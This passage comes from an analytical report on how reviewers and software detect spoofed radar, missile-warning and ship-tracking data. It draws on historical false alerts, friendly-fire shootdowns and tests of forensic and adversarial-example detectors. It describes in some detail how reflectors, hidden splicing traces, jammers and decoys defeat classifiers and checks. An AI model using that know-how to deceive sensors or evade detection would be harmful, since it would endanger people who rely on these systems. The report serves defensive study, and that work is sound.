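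Novak and colleagues also tested the classifier on 499 images of two vehicles for which it had no templates, the HMMWV (an American light utility vehicle) and a truck. The right answer for these was "unknown".

| Resolution | Sharpened by software | Correct answers on all test images | Vehicles without templates called "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 metres | No | 93.9% | 88% |
| 0.3 metres | Yes | 96.4% | 94% |
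| 0.5 metres | No | 84.1% | 61% |
| 1 metre | No | 45.4% | 39% |
| 1 metre | Yes | 73.4% | 65% |

At one-metre resolution and without sharpening, the classifier misclassified 145 of 244 images of the HMMWV as an M113 armoured personnel carrier. An analyst reviewing one of these images would have seen it beside the best-fitting M113 template. Novak and colleagues measured how often the classifier was right but not how often analysts corrected it.

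Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense*, collected the opinions of four operators of JSTARS, an aircraft that watches the ground with radar, including their ideas about what the display should contain. The four had tried automatic target recognition (ATR) software for finding mobile missile launchers. The software drew coloured boxes around possible launchers and labelled each with the missile's position, such as "TEL UP" for one ready to fire. A separate window showed the probability that the label was right.

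Three of the four operators wanted the probability next to the label, and one suggested a simple figure such as 60, 70 or 80%. The operators also wanted to be able to hide the software's marks, and several asked for the object's height, width and length. Hiding the marks would let an operator form an opinion before seeing the software's, and the operator could check the measurements against the shadow.

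The confidence figure would be less useful against a spoofer. In SAIP it reflected how closely a chip matched a template, so a decoy that matched well would get a high score. One of the JSTARS operators wrote, "If it's a decoy, just say decoy". Software can identify a decoy only if the decoy differs from the real thing in some way the software measures.

The four operators rated the cue boxes' effect on situational awareness at an average of 4.75 out of 5. Nobody recorded whether the operators' identifications were right, and in See and colleagues' experiment, people using similar boxes became more confident but no more accurate. The operators also complained that opening the ATR display hid their normal map. One wanted the results on the same screen as information about threats and enemy units, so that they would be easier to compare.

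*Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a report by the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, concluded that automatic target recognition (ATR) could help analysts but not replace their judgement. On single radar images with a resolution of one metre, the software produced up to a hundred times too many false alarms to screen everything that one Global Hawk could collect. The board expected ATR to perform worse in complex scenes, and worse still against decoys and camouflage. It also found that ATR displays often replaced one kind of confusion with another, which was one reason analysts resisted them.

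According to the same report, Air Force commanders preferred an ordinary camera on a clear day and a heat camera on a clear night. They used SAR only when neither would work. A reviewer was therefore most likely to receive a radar image when cloud had already ruled out the obvious check, comparing it with a camera image.

Much of this work in the American forces now goes through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts imagery, detections and other reports on one map. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could identify a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's software was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures concern ordinary errors rather than spoofing, and the software has probably improved since. In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of Maven's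 image recognition, said the agency had begun sending out some intelligence products that no person had worked on, in a template that marks them as machine-made. The recipient is then the first person to review the product, and may have neither the image chip nor the source data. A single fused symbol can also hide a disagreement between two sources, and public descriptions of Maven give little information about whether users can see such disagreements.

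### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The four incidents below are much better documented than daily practice. The first three involved faults and human mistakes. Only the last, which involved false tracks of warships, was plainly deception.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, processed missile warnings inside a mountain in Colorado. It sent the results to the Pentagon, to a backup command post, and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes satellites that detected the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars that tracked the missile itself. The duty officers saw processed results, such as the number of missiles, which are about as far from the source data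 as a fused track is.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a simulated attack had got into the live system. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure. The staff could still check the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Before the alert ended, the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off without him, and ten fighters had also taken off.

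The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a more dramatic account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, a third call told him that other warning systems had reported no launches. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and the date is somewhat uncertain. The Archive places the calls in November 1979, but the hour and the figure of 2,200, with its twos and zeros, would also fit the next case.

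At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The display cleared, but soon it showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and the Pentagon's display began to show an attack too. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment had caused the false warnings. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

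SAC and the Pentagon had a second display that received data directly from the satellites and from the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, and they could also telephone NORAD. When SAC's staff called, NORAD told them it had no sign of a launch. SAC nevertheless sent its bomber crews to start their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Hart and Goldwater report that within minutes all the command posts had decided the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

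The second and third reasons depended on the fault being random. A spoofer would try to make the numbers plausible and send the same ones to everybody. The simulated attack of 1979 was more like spoofing, since its designers had meant it to look real and it appeared on several commands' screens at once. The best remaining evidence against it came from the sensors.

In both years, staff could identify the false alarm by checking the sensors because the false data had entered the system downstream of them. If an adversary had produced a false heat signal that the satellites recorded, SAC's direct display would have shown it too, and the staff would have had to wait for the radars. Hart and Goldwater put that wait at several minutes for missiles launched from the Soviet Union, which would take about half an hour to arrive.

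In June 1980 NORAD's staff also could not see what their own equipment was sending to the other command posts, although they could see what the sensors reported. NORAD later added a display that showed what was being sent and removed the missile count from its test message. SAC's duty officer previously had to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Under most conditions, his new instructions required him to first compare NORAD's data with the data that came directly from the sensors.

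Official accounts disagree about how dangerous the false warnings were. Senators Hart and Goldwater write that the United States was nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, states that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". In testimony four years later, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were probably right that nobody was about to launch missiles, but the auditors had reason to worry about the alerts themselves, because the Soviet Union might have noticed them. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

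It is harder to judge how well the staff could tell true warnings from false ones. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 147 conferences to discuss detections of possible threats to North America, and none turned out to be an attack. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right every time, and d′ can't be calculated because there were no real attacks from which to measure a hit rate.

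### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The software had mistaken one aircraft for a ballistic missile and the other for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar. The aircraft mistaken for an anti-radiation missile was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The other was an American fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

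The batteries had few ways to check these labels. One was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio on the ground sends a coded question and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Radar aircraft and warships in the area might have had better information, but the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were missing. The board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Even its link to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

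The crew that shot down the Tornado believed that the missile was coming for them and followed their rules for self-defence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the contributing factors included the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The Defense Science Board also blamed the way Patriot worked. It was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

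Automatic operation makes sense when many missiles arrive at once. In this war, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have labeled about four flights as missiles, along with the nine real ones. Almost a third of its missile labels would have been wrong.

The board recommended giving operators more control. That would help a crew that had time to check the software's label against other information, but a crew that had only the radar track the software used would have little reason to overrule it.

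In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy missile site. None of these cases involved spoofing.

### USS Gettysburg in 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships. The cruiser's crew mistook two of the Truman's F/A-18 fighters, which were returning to the carrier, for anti-ship missiles. The cruiser's displays had shown both aircraft as "unknown".

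Several systems that might have corrected the error were not working properly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation, describes repeated failures of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, whose display was sometimes out of date and whose replies sometimes did not match the tracks. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out several times. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

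Even so, The Washington Times (2025) reports that, according to the investigation, "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the contacts were friendly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed blue (friendly) tracks where the display had previously shown a cruise missile, but by then the engagement had begun.

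The cruiser fired two missiles. The first destroyed a fighter whose two crew members had ejected seconds earlier, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another fighter. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". For almost five minutes after the first report, the officer in charge of the watch at the strike group's headquarters gave no order to cease fire.

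The IFF fault became more dangerous after a change of shift, because the people who had just taken over in the cruiser's combat centre did not know about it and could easily take the absence of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy. Suppose that 90 of 100 contacts are friendly aircraft and ten are missiles. If a working IFF system misses 5% of the friendly aircraft, an average of 4.5 aircraft and all ten missiles are silent, so a silent contact has a 69% chance of being a missile. If the system has failed completely, all 100 contacts are silent and the chance is only 10%. An operator needs to know whether the system has failed, but without a fault warning on the display, a silent contact looks the same in both cases.

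The investigators blamed the captain as well as the equipment. They concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, weak cohesion and the failure of people on the cruiser to speak up forcefully, but leaves out the technical faults. A Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system. Either better teamwork or a working IFF display might have prevented the shooting.

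In 1980, SAC's staff had a second display that worked, and they knew what it meant if it was blank. The cruiser's crew also had other sources of information, but some had failed, others worked only intermittently, and nobody had told the new watch which ones to trust.

A more recent shootdown of American aircraft in Kuwait may eventually add to this record. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that officials had acknowledged friendly fire but not explained it, and that accounts differed on whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. We cannot say what the operators saw until investigators publish their findings.

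### Warships that were somewhere else

Large ships broadcast their name, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. Websites combine these broadcasts to show the ships on a map. In June 2021, such maps showed two warships, the British HMS Defender and the Dutch HNLMS Evertsen, leaving Odesa in Ukraine at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea.

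Both ships had stayed in Odesa. Live webcams showed them at the quay, and the naval analyst H. I. Sutton used the cameras to expose the false tracks within days. The tracks could have been provocative, because Russia claims the waters around Crimea. A few days later HMS Defender did sail through those waters, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots.

Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then searched for similar messages and found false tracks for nearly a hundred warships. AIS data from September 2020, for example, showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and several escorts heading towards the Irish Sea, but a satellite image showed empty water at their supposed positions. Nobody has publicly established who made the tracks.

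This is the clearest example of outsiders exposing false data by checking it against another source. It was also a fairly easy case. Ships report their own AIS positions, so a position can appear on the map without any sensor measuring it. To make the same ship appear on radar, a spoofer would also have to produce false echoes. The analysts had days or months to find a suitable image, and an aircraft carrier is hard to overlook in one. A duty officer who saw the track on a cloudy night might have had no image to compare it with.

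### Reports of deception from Ukraine

Many reports from the war in Ukraine describe deliberate deception, but few record what a reviewer saw. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a deception he carried out himself on the front near Pokrovsk in January 2025. His unit knew that Russian forces were listening to its radio but did not know who held a certain trench. He radioed a call for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's heat camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker there to search the trench.

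The Russians had received a real radio signal with false content, so analyzing the waveform would not necessarily have exposed the deception. They sent someone to look, as a careful reviewer should, and this showed the Ukrainians that the Russians held the trench. Checking a suspicious report can therefore give away information, and an adversary may send a false report to provoke the check.

Maurin describes how Russia deceives radar by flying cheap foam and plywood drones, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, among armed Shahed attack drones. They carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that reflects radar waves back toward their source, so that a small drone returns an echo close to a Shahed's. According to media reports he cites, these decoys have made up about half of some swarms.

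The radar correctly detects a flying object, but a reviewer who suspects a decoy may still have to treat it as armed. The decoys then succeed by wasting ammunition. If half the drones are decoys and the defenders fire a $1 million missile at each drone, they spend $2 million for every armed drone. With a $2,500 interceptor drone, they spend $5,000. Ukraine has developed such interceptors, so defenders can spend less on shooting down decoys, though the decoys are no easier to recognise.

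These reports don't show how often operators or software mistook a decoy for a Shahed. Maurin also argues that armies should use decoys against automated classifiers, but he calls the effect on them a proposal, "not an observed result". His caution is more credible because he founded a company that makes decoys and so has an interest in their success. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army To Deceive Its Enemies*, nevertheless reports that this kind of deception is becoming a main task for drones in the US Army's new plans.

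The public record is even thinner for spoofed SAR images. No well-documented wartime case has come to light in which an analyst confirmed or rejected a spoofed image and others could examine both the image and the ground truth.

### Whether outside data saved the reviewers

These cases suggest that reviewers need a second source of data. The missile warnings and the false ship tracks support this, since people exposed both by checking a source that the false data had not passed through. The Patriot and Gettysburg cases support it less directly. Those crews had second sources in principle, but the sources had failed or nobody consulted them in time. On the Gettysburg, a silent IFF system may also have made the wrong answer look more likely.

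The evidence reviewers could use depended greatly on how much time they had. SAC's officers had the direct sensor data in the same room, while the people who checked the ship tracks could search an archive. A reviewer with a minute to decide can use only what is already on the screen or available over an open telephone line.

Faults are also easier to expose than a determined adversary, because a fault isn't designed to keep two displays consistent. A spoofer who knew that SAC compared NORAD's data with the satellites' would try to deceive both, or wait until one was out of action. If a strict rule required two sources to agree, the spoofer could block one, and the reviewer might then dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater ask whether the staff who dealt so well with false data in June 1980 could have recognised a real attack that followed it.

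A more basic problem is how cases become known. Suppose spoofers deceive 100 reviewers into confirming false targets. Months later, analysts compare 20 of the cases with satellite images and publish the results. Every known case would then include outside data, even though that data had not helped any of the reviewers. The other 80 would remain on file as confirmed targets. Investigators need outside data to confirm successes too. The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements as definite successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as only probable.

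A shootdown of a friendly aircraft, by contrast, almost always comes to light, because someone notices that the aircraft is missing. Investigators then know the aircraft was friendly and can pick out the evidence that suggested it. The "multiple data points" on the Gettysburg may have been much harder to recognise among dozens of others during an attack. To judge how useful such evidence is, investigators would also have to count the times when similar evidence was misleading, or when a crew used it correctly and nothing happened.

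Counts of false data rarely exist, even for ordinary faults. NORAD's spokesmen told Senators Hart and Goldwater that its equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but this was an estimate because nobody had kept a record before June 1980.

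## Tests of checks that go beyond the picture

A reviewer who doubts a radar image might ask for images from other directions, the recording behind the image, or data from another sensor. Software can also flag an image unlike those it was trained on. A second source exposed the false missile warnings of 1980 and the false ship tracks of 2021, but those cases don't show how often such checks work. Researchers have tested versions of all four checks, mostly in simulation. The table shows which deceptions each check could expose, based on those tests and on how the check works.

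| Check | Edited image file | False echoes from a jammer | Reflectors on a real vehicle | Full-size decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from other directions | Yes, if the other files are intact | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Source data | Yes, if the recording is intact | Sometimes | No | No |
| Independent sensor | Yes | Yes, unless the jammer reaches it too | Usually | Only if the decoy looks wrong to it |
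| Software alarm | Sometimes | Little evidence | Often, in simulation | Unlikely |

### Images from other directions

A solid object should have consistent dimensions in images taken from different angles. Suppose a radar takes two images of a vehicle 2.4 metres high, with the beam meeting the ground at 45 degrees in the first and 20 degrees in the second. The vehicle's shadow should be 2.4 metres long in the first image and 6.6 metres long in the second. If an intruder pasted the same vehicle and shadow into both, the second image would imply a height of less than 0.9 metres. A reviewer who knows the two angles can do this calculation in a minute.

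An intruder who can reach only one of several files has a harder task. *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models* (2020), which did not use radar images, tested a classifier that combines several views of an object. Changing one view caused errors at most 0.41% of the time. The highest error rate in the study's wider tests was 31%, compared with at least 58% for classifiers that used a single view.

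Reflectors on a vehicle are there every time it is imaged, so this protection doesn't work against them. Lemeire and colleagues designed arrangements of reflectors to work from all sides, and one of them fooled the classifier on 71.0% of the test chips for the howitzer in the MSTAR collection. A reviewer with several images would see the added bright points appear and disappear, but the vehicle's own bright points do the same.

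Comparing the labels might work better than comparing the points. If four reflectors fooled the classifier 69.1% of the time, and success from one direction were independent of success from another, three images from different directions would receive a mix of right and wrong labels 64% of the time (1 − 0.691³ − 0.309³). But three labels for an untouched vehicle would often conflict too, because classifiers do badly at unfamiliar viewing angles.

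*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) describes a defence that needs no extra flights. Software generates views of the object from other angles using a single image. Computed perturbations do not carry over consistently to the new views, which may protect the classifier. But these views give the reviewer no new evidence about what is in the field, because everything in them comes from the original image or the software's training. If the original image shows a good decoy tank from the north, the software would probably generate a convincing view of a tank from the east.

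### Source data and traces of tampering

Forensic software looks for the marks that editing leaves in a file. In *Amplitude SAR Imagery Splicing Localization*, Cannas, Bonettini and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody had yet studied the integrity of SAR images. Their method locates regions pasted in from another image, and it did better on SAR images than tools made for photographs did.

In *Hiding Local Manipulations on SAR Images*, Mandelli, Cannas and colleagues (2024) tested such detectors against a forger who tries to hide the marks. They cut satellite images of Rome, Dublin, Gaza and the mountains of northern Italy into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They pasted a square, 128 pixels wide, from elsewhere in the same satellite product into each test tile, then used three detectors to look for the pasted pixels. They had trained the detectors on the same products, so conditions were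 about as favourable to detection as they could be.

The detectors were nearly perfect when the forger did not hide the marks. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen pasted pixel higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. It averaged 0.99 or more, where guessing would give 0.5. After the forger hid the marks, the AUC fell to 0.77, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.0. F1, which combines the share of pasted pixels found with the share of flagged pixels that were pasted, fell by 62.5%, to 0.37.

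F1 fell further because the pasted square covers only 1.6% of the tile. A detector that wrongly marks 3% of the genuine pixels produces about 31,000 false positives, nearly twice the number of pixels in the square. An analyst reading the map would see suspicious patches all over the tile.

The forger in this test had not studied any of the detectors. The two that are normally the most accurate lost the most accuracy, so an analyst who chose the one that is normally best would have done worse than with the third. An older method of hiding edits, designed for photographs, hardly affected the detectors, so a developer who tested only against that method would not have discovered the problem.

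Mandelli and colleagues also inserted tanks from the MSTAR collection into the satellite images. The detectors could still find at least the outline of the pasted area, with some difficulty, until the forger hid the marks. After that, their maps no longer separated the tank from its surroundings, although its bright peak remained visible. A reviewer would have seen a tank and no forensic evidence of forgery. Training the detectors on such forgeries helps, but the researchers say it doesn't fully solve the problem. They tested only forged images, so the results don't show how often a detector would flag a genuine one.

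All three detectors use amplitude but not phase. Suppose an intruder hides a parked tank by pasting grass over it in the image. The picture shows undisturbed ground, but the pasted phases come from another patch of grass and should not match those from an earlier pass. Coherent change detection, which compares phases between passes, would then show a change where the picture shows none. Wind and rain also disturb the phase of grass, so a mismatch would justify a closer look but would not prove tampering. Mandelli and colleagues did not test this idea.

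Source data can also hold traces of false echoes, and normal processing removes some of them. A radar finds echoes by comparing the incoming signal with a copy of its own pulse, a step called matched filtering. Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AWSPNet*, study a radar that transmits from several antennas at once. They explain that matched filtering in this radar turns false targets into peaks that look like real ones, so they gave their network the echoes as they were before matched filtering. In simulations, the network classified 90.45% of signals correctly when the noise was four times as powerful as the signal.

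One such trace comes from a digital jammer's memory, which stores the radar's pulse in a limited number of phase steps. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes proposals to detect jamming by the errors this causes. A stored phase can be wrong by up to 11 degrees with 16 steps but only up to 0.7 degrees with 256, so better equipment leaves a fainter trace.

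Detectors that start from raw echoes can use information that finished images may lack. Zhu and colleagues, in *Convex-Decomposition-Based Evaluation of SAR Scene Deception Jamming Oriented to Detection*, built their jammed scenes from images that software had already compressed and smoothed, so their detection network could not have used phase or much of the original speckle. But Jia and colleagues note that networks trained on one set of signals often do much worse when the signals change, and that recordings of real jamming are scarce. The 90.45% result is therefore a poor guide to performance against an unfamiliar jammer.

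### Authentic data of a false object

Even a perfect test for tampering would not detect decoys. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 1,000 images as showing tanks, of which 900 show real tanks, 90 show decoys and 10 are edited files. A perfect test would remove the 10 edited files and raise the share of real tanks from 90% to 90.9%. If there were 90 edited files and 10 decoys instead, the share would rise to 98.9%. An adversary who learned that the other side checks its files would have good reason to build more decoys.

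A digital signature has the same limit. If the radar signs each recording as it makes it, the reviewer can later confirm that nobody has changed the file. But the signature would also be valid on an image of a decoy, or on one containing false echoes that arrived through the antenna, because the radar recorded exactly what it received.

A "verified" mark could do harm if a reviewer took it to mean that the target was real. Like the cue boxes in the experiment by See and colleagues, it might make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. A safer display would state what the software had checked, for example "file unchanged since recording".

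### A second sensor

Comparing the positions reported by radars in different places is a good way to expose a jammer. Suppose two radars stand 40 kilometres apart on an east-west line, and an aircraft flies midway between them, 15 kilometres to the north. Each radar should measure a distance of 25 kilometres, but the aircraft carries a jammer that delays the echoes so that each measures 30. Since the false echoes still arrive from the aircraft's direction, the western radar places it 24 kilometres east and 18 kilometres north of itself. The eastern radar places it 8 kilometres west of that point, so the two positions cannot both be correct for a single aircraft.

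An operator with only one of these radars would see a believable aircraft at 30 kilometres. Adding the other radar could let the operator catch the deception, provided the display showed both reports and not just their average.

Calatrava and colleagues review many methods built on this principle. Some compare the signals themselves and treat too much agreement as suspicious. A real aircraft reflects differently in different directions, so its echoes at separate receivers have little in common, while a jammer's signals are highly correlated. This is slightly counterintuitive for a reviewer, because close agreement between sensors usually seems reassuring.

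Calatrava and colleagues list several limits of these methods. Some assume there is only one jammer. Others require an engineer to choose a threshold by hand, or rely on a neural network that may have learned the peculiarities of a simulation. Adversaries are also developing jammers, including swarms of drones, that work together against radar networks. If the jammers can coordinate the delays that each radar receives, the false positions might agree.

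Adding more radars won't expose a physical decoy, because the decoy is a real object at the position they all report. Calatrava and colleagues describe decoys that an aircraft tows on a cable and others that fly by themselves, designed to seem a more convincing target than the real one. A different kind of sensor is more likely to expose a decoy, but only if its errors have different causes from the radars' errors.

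Suppose a heat camera shows a warm engine for 80% of real tanks and 10% of decoys. If the radar image leaves even odds that an object is a tank, a warm engine raises the odds to 8 to 1, or an 89% chance. If the adversary puts heaters in the decoys and 80% of them now look warm, a warm engine leaves the odds even. The camera works as well as before, but the same decoys now look like tanks on both the camera and the radar.

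### Software alarms

An alarm for suspicious inputs needs no second sensor or extra flight. The one that Ye and colleagues described in 2024 is an early result. They used a Bayesian neural network, in which each internal setting is a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The software classifies an image many times, drawing new settings each time, and measures how much the answers conflict:

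uncertainty = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the set of probabilities that run i gives to the possible labels, and H is entropy, which is one bit for an even split between two labels and zero when one label has all the probability. Suppose half the runs give "tank" a probability of 1 and the other half give "truck" a probability of 1. The average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each run has an entropy of 0, so the uncertainty is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. This image lies outside what the network learned. If every run instead gives the two labels equal probability, the uncertainty is 1 − 1 = 0, and the image is just a hard case. The alarm sounds when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

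Ye and colleagues tested the alarm on three networks, with one, two or three simulated scatterers added to each altered chip. With the threshold set for about 10% false alarms, it caught 66% to 86% of the altered images, and at 20% it caught 81% to 92%. The results at the 10% setting correspond to a d′ of 1.7 to 2.4, better than most of the radiologists achieved with false scans, although the tasks are hardly comparable. The researchers chose the threshold using 50 altered images from the same attack, whereas a military user might have no examples of a future attack.

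The software also draws a map of the pixels that most influenced the label. Maps that highlighted 100 of the chip's 7,744 pixels located 69% to 94% of the added scatterers, while maps that highlighted 10 pixels located 24% to 74%. The maps generally located a smaller share of the scatterers when there were more of them.

No people took part in the tests, and Ye and colleagues drew the maps only for altered images. The software always highlights 100 pixels, so after a false alarm all of them would be unaltered, and a reviewer might well mistake the vehicle's own corners for added reflectors. An experiment with reviewers would need to include false alarms to show whether the maps help people tell real corners from added reflectors.

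These tests did not use an adaptive attacker either. The program chose scatterers to fool the classifier but did not try to keep the uncertainty low. An attacker who knew about the alarm could try to do both, and the tests did not measure how far the 66% to 86% would then fall.

*Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) did test an attacker who knew the check. Its alarm uses a quantity called energy:

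E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is the raw score that the network gives label i for image x. Scores of 12, 2 and 1 and scores of 5, −5 and −6 both make the network more than 99.9% confident in the first label, because confidence depends only on the differences. The energies are about −12 and −5. The higher energy suggests an unfamiliar image, which the confidence figure on a reviewer's screen would not reveal.

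The study also tested attacks that sought low energy as well as a wrong label. Fewer than 10% of them fooled the classifier, a much lower rate than before. This is encouraging, but the attacks used only two fairly simple methods and one fixed balance between the two goals. A more persistent attacker would try others, and the study describes the resistance as preliminary. The alarm was also less effective against an attack that refined its changes in several steps across the whole image. All the attacks altered pixels, so the results may not apply to reflectors in a field.

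### How many alarms are right

The test by Ye and colleagues used equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. With that mix, and at the best rates for the stricter threshold, about 90% of alarms (86 of every 96) would be right. Altered images are probably much rarer in practice.

Suppose 1 image in 100 is altered. In a set of 10,000 images, the alarm catches 86 of the 100 altered ones and also sounds for 990 of the 9,900 unaltered ones. Only 86 of the 1,076 alarms, or 8%, are right. At the lower detection rate of 66%, about 6% of alarms are right. For half the alarms to be right at 86% detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

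Reviewers may start to dismiss alarms that are wrong 92% of the time, and would then throw away the 86 correct ones too.

The alarm could still help decide where to use scarcer checks, such as a heat camera's view or a second radar pass. Checking only the flagged images would take 1,076 requests instead of 10,000. Among the images without an alarm, 0.16% are altered, compared with 1% of all images. The reviewer needs to understand that an alarm means an image should be checked first, and that an image without one may still be altered.

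Alarms may also be more informative in groups. At a 10% false alarm rate, 100 ordinary images should produce about 10 alarms, give or take three. If an adversary had altered 30 of them, the alarm would sound about 33 times. An officer could notice the excess without knowing which images were false. But a new kind of terrain could also set off many alarms, so the officer would need to know the normal alarm rate for similar places.

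### Models that read radar images

A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, could serve as a second reader. In *SARLANG-1M* (2025), three SAR experts and three lay people answered the same 30 questions about radar images. The experts averaged 57.8% and the lay people 27.8%. The best model scored 63.3% after training on more questions from the same collection, while models without that training scored between 26.7% and 53.3%. The best model beat the experts' average by less than two questions, so this test can't establish which reads radar images better.

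Such models seem better at naming a target than at finding it, so a reviewer who asks one to point out the suspicious part of a scene is relying on its weaker skill. *SARChat-Bench-2M* (2025) tested 16 models, and most identified targets correctly more than 90% of the time. Accuracy was below 40% when a scene held several targets and the model had to locate one from a description. General-purpose models did less well in *FUSAR-KLIP* (2025), where GPT-5 scored 67% for recognising targets and 35% for counting them, and Gemini 3 scored 40% and 21%. Newer models may do better.

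The most recent review, *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers 116 models for radar and other overhead images, 40 of which use language. Based on published scores, the language models built for SAR were not significantly better than those trained on a mixture of overhead images. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of labelled radar data. They also write that researchers have not done enough to test how reliably the SAR models interpret the physics of an image, a skill needed to check a shadow against a viewing angle.

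The questions in these tests are about what an image contains, not whether it is genuine. A better model might detect a wrong shadow that a tired reviewer missed, but it would still be limited to what the same picture shows.
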